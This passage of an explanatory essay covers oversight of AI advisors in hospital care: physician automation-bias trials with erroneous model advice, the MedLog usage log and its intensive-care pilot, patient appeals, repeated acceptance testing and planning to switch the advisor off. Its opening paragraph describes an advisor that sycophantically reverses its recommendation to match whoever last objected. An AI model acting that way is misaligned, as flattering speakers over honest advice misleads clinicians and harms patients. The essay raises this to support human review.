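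An advisor that agrees with whoever spoke last can easily seem respectful. It will recommend the tube when the patient asks for it, then the mask when a relative objects. It should change its advice if the relative brings new information, such as a written refusal, but not merely because the relative disapproves.

### Do doctors catch the errors?

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives reason to doubt that having a doctor make the final decision is enough to address worries about AI, although hospitals often promise this. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% of participants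 consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The trial doesn't show how much of the gap came from doctors following bad advice. The comparison group had good advice, which may have raised its scores, so the doctors given bad advice might have done only slightly better with none. The cases also concerned diagnosis, and a doctor who has just heard a patient ask for the tube may be more willing to reject advice against it. Still, although the doctors had recent training and were free to ignore the model, their review did not remove the effect of its errors.

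A hospital can measure this in its own staff with the design of another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In that trial, 72 physicians worked through six cases, and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for three of them contained serious errors. Mixing good and bad advice lets the hospital count both the errors doctors accept and the good advice they reject. The second count matters because a doctor who rejects all the advice avoids every error but loses the benefit of the tool.

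Review is more likely to be independent if the reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the advisor's recommendation. A second doctor who starts from that recommendation may repeat the first doctor's mistake, and the record will then show two doctors agreeing.

### Logs, appeals and review after deployment

Doctors at the bedside cannot see some of an AI advisor's failures. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record of every use of a medical AI model. Its nine fields are a header with the time and an identifier, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. Staff or software can add the outcomes and feedback later.

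In a pilot with 212 intensive care patients in Bern, Noori and colleagues logged the alarms from a system that warned of circulatory and respiratory failure. The logs confirmed a complaint from doctors: 16.5% of the alarms came in the first hour after admission, when staff were already watching the patient closely. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians.

The records also showed that predicted risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under two hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor at the bedside could not have seen this pattern from one patient's reassuring score. An advisor could make a similar mistake with a patient's wishes by treating a statement from last year as current, so the log should include the date of her account.

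MedLog lets hospitals save storage by recording some uses in less detail. For this kind of advisor, the hospital should keep the full record whenever the advice conflicts with what the patient wants, because such cases may be rare and are the most worth checking. The records will contain intimate statements about illness and death, so few people should have access to them.

Logs alone also can't reveal a self-fulfilling forecast, so reviewers should examine individual decisions to withhold treatment as well as comparing forecasts with deaths.

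The patient must be able to appeal while an appeal can still help her. In a treatment decision, she or her surrogate should be able to correct the record of what she said and get a second opinion from a doctor who has not seen the AI advisor's advice. For allocation decisions, the hospital needs a reviewer on duty at all hours. If no appeal ever succeeds, the decisions may be sound, or the reviewers may be approving every decision they see. The hospital can find out which by giving reviewers practice appeals that contain known errors.

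The hospital should repeat the acceptance test after every change to the model, its instructions or the data it receives, and at regular intervals in between. A repeat with 60 pairs has about a 30% chance of missing a new failure rate of 2%, compared with about 0.2% for a repeat with 300. Before the advisor goes into use, the hospital should also decide which results will lead it to switch the advisor off, who has the authority to do so, and how staff will work without it the same night.
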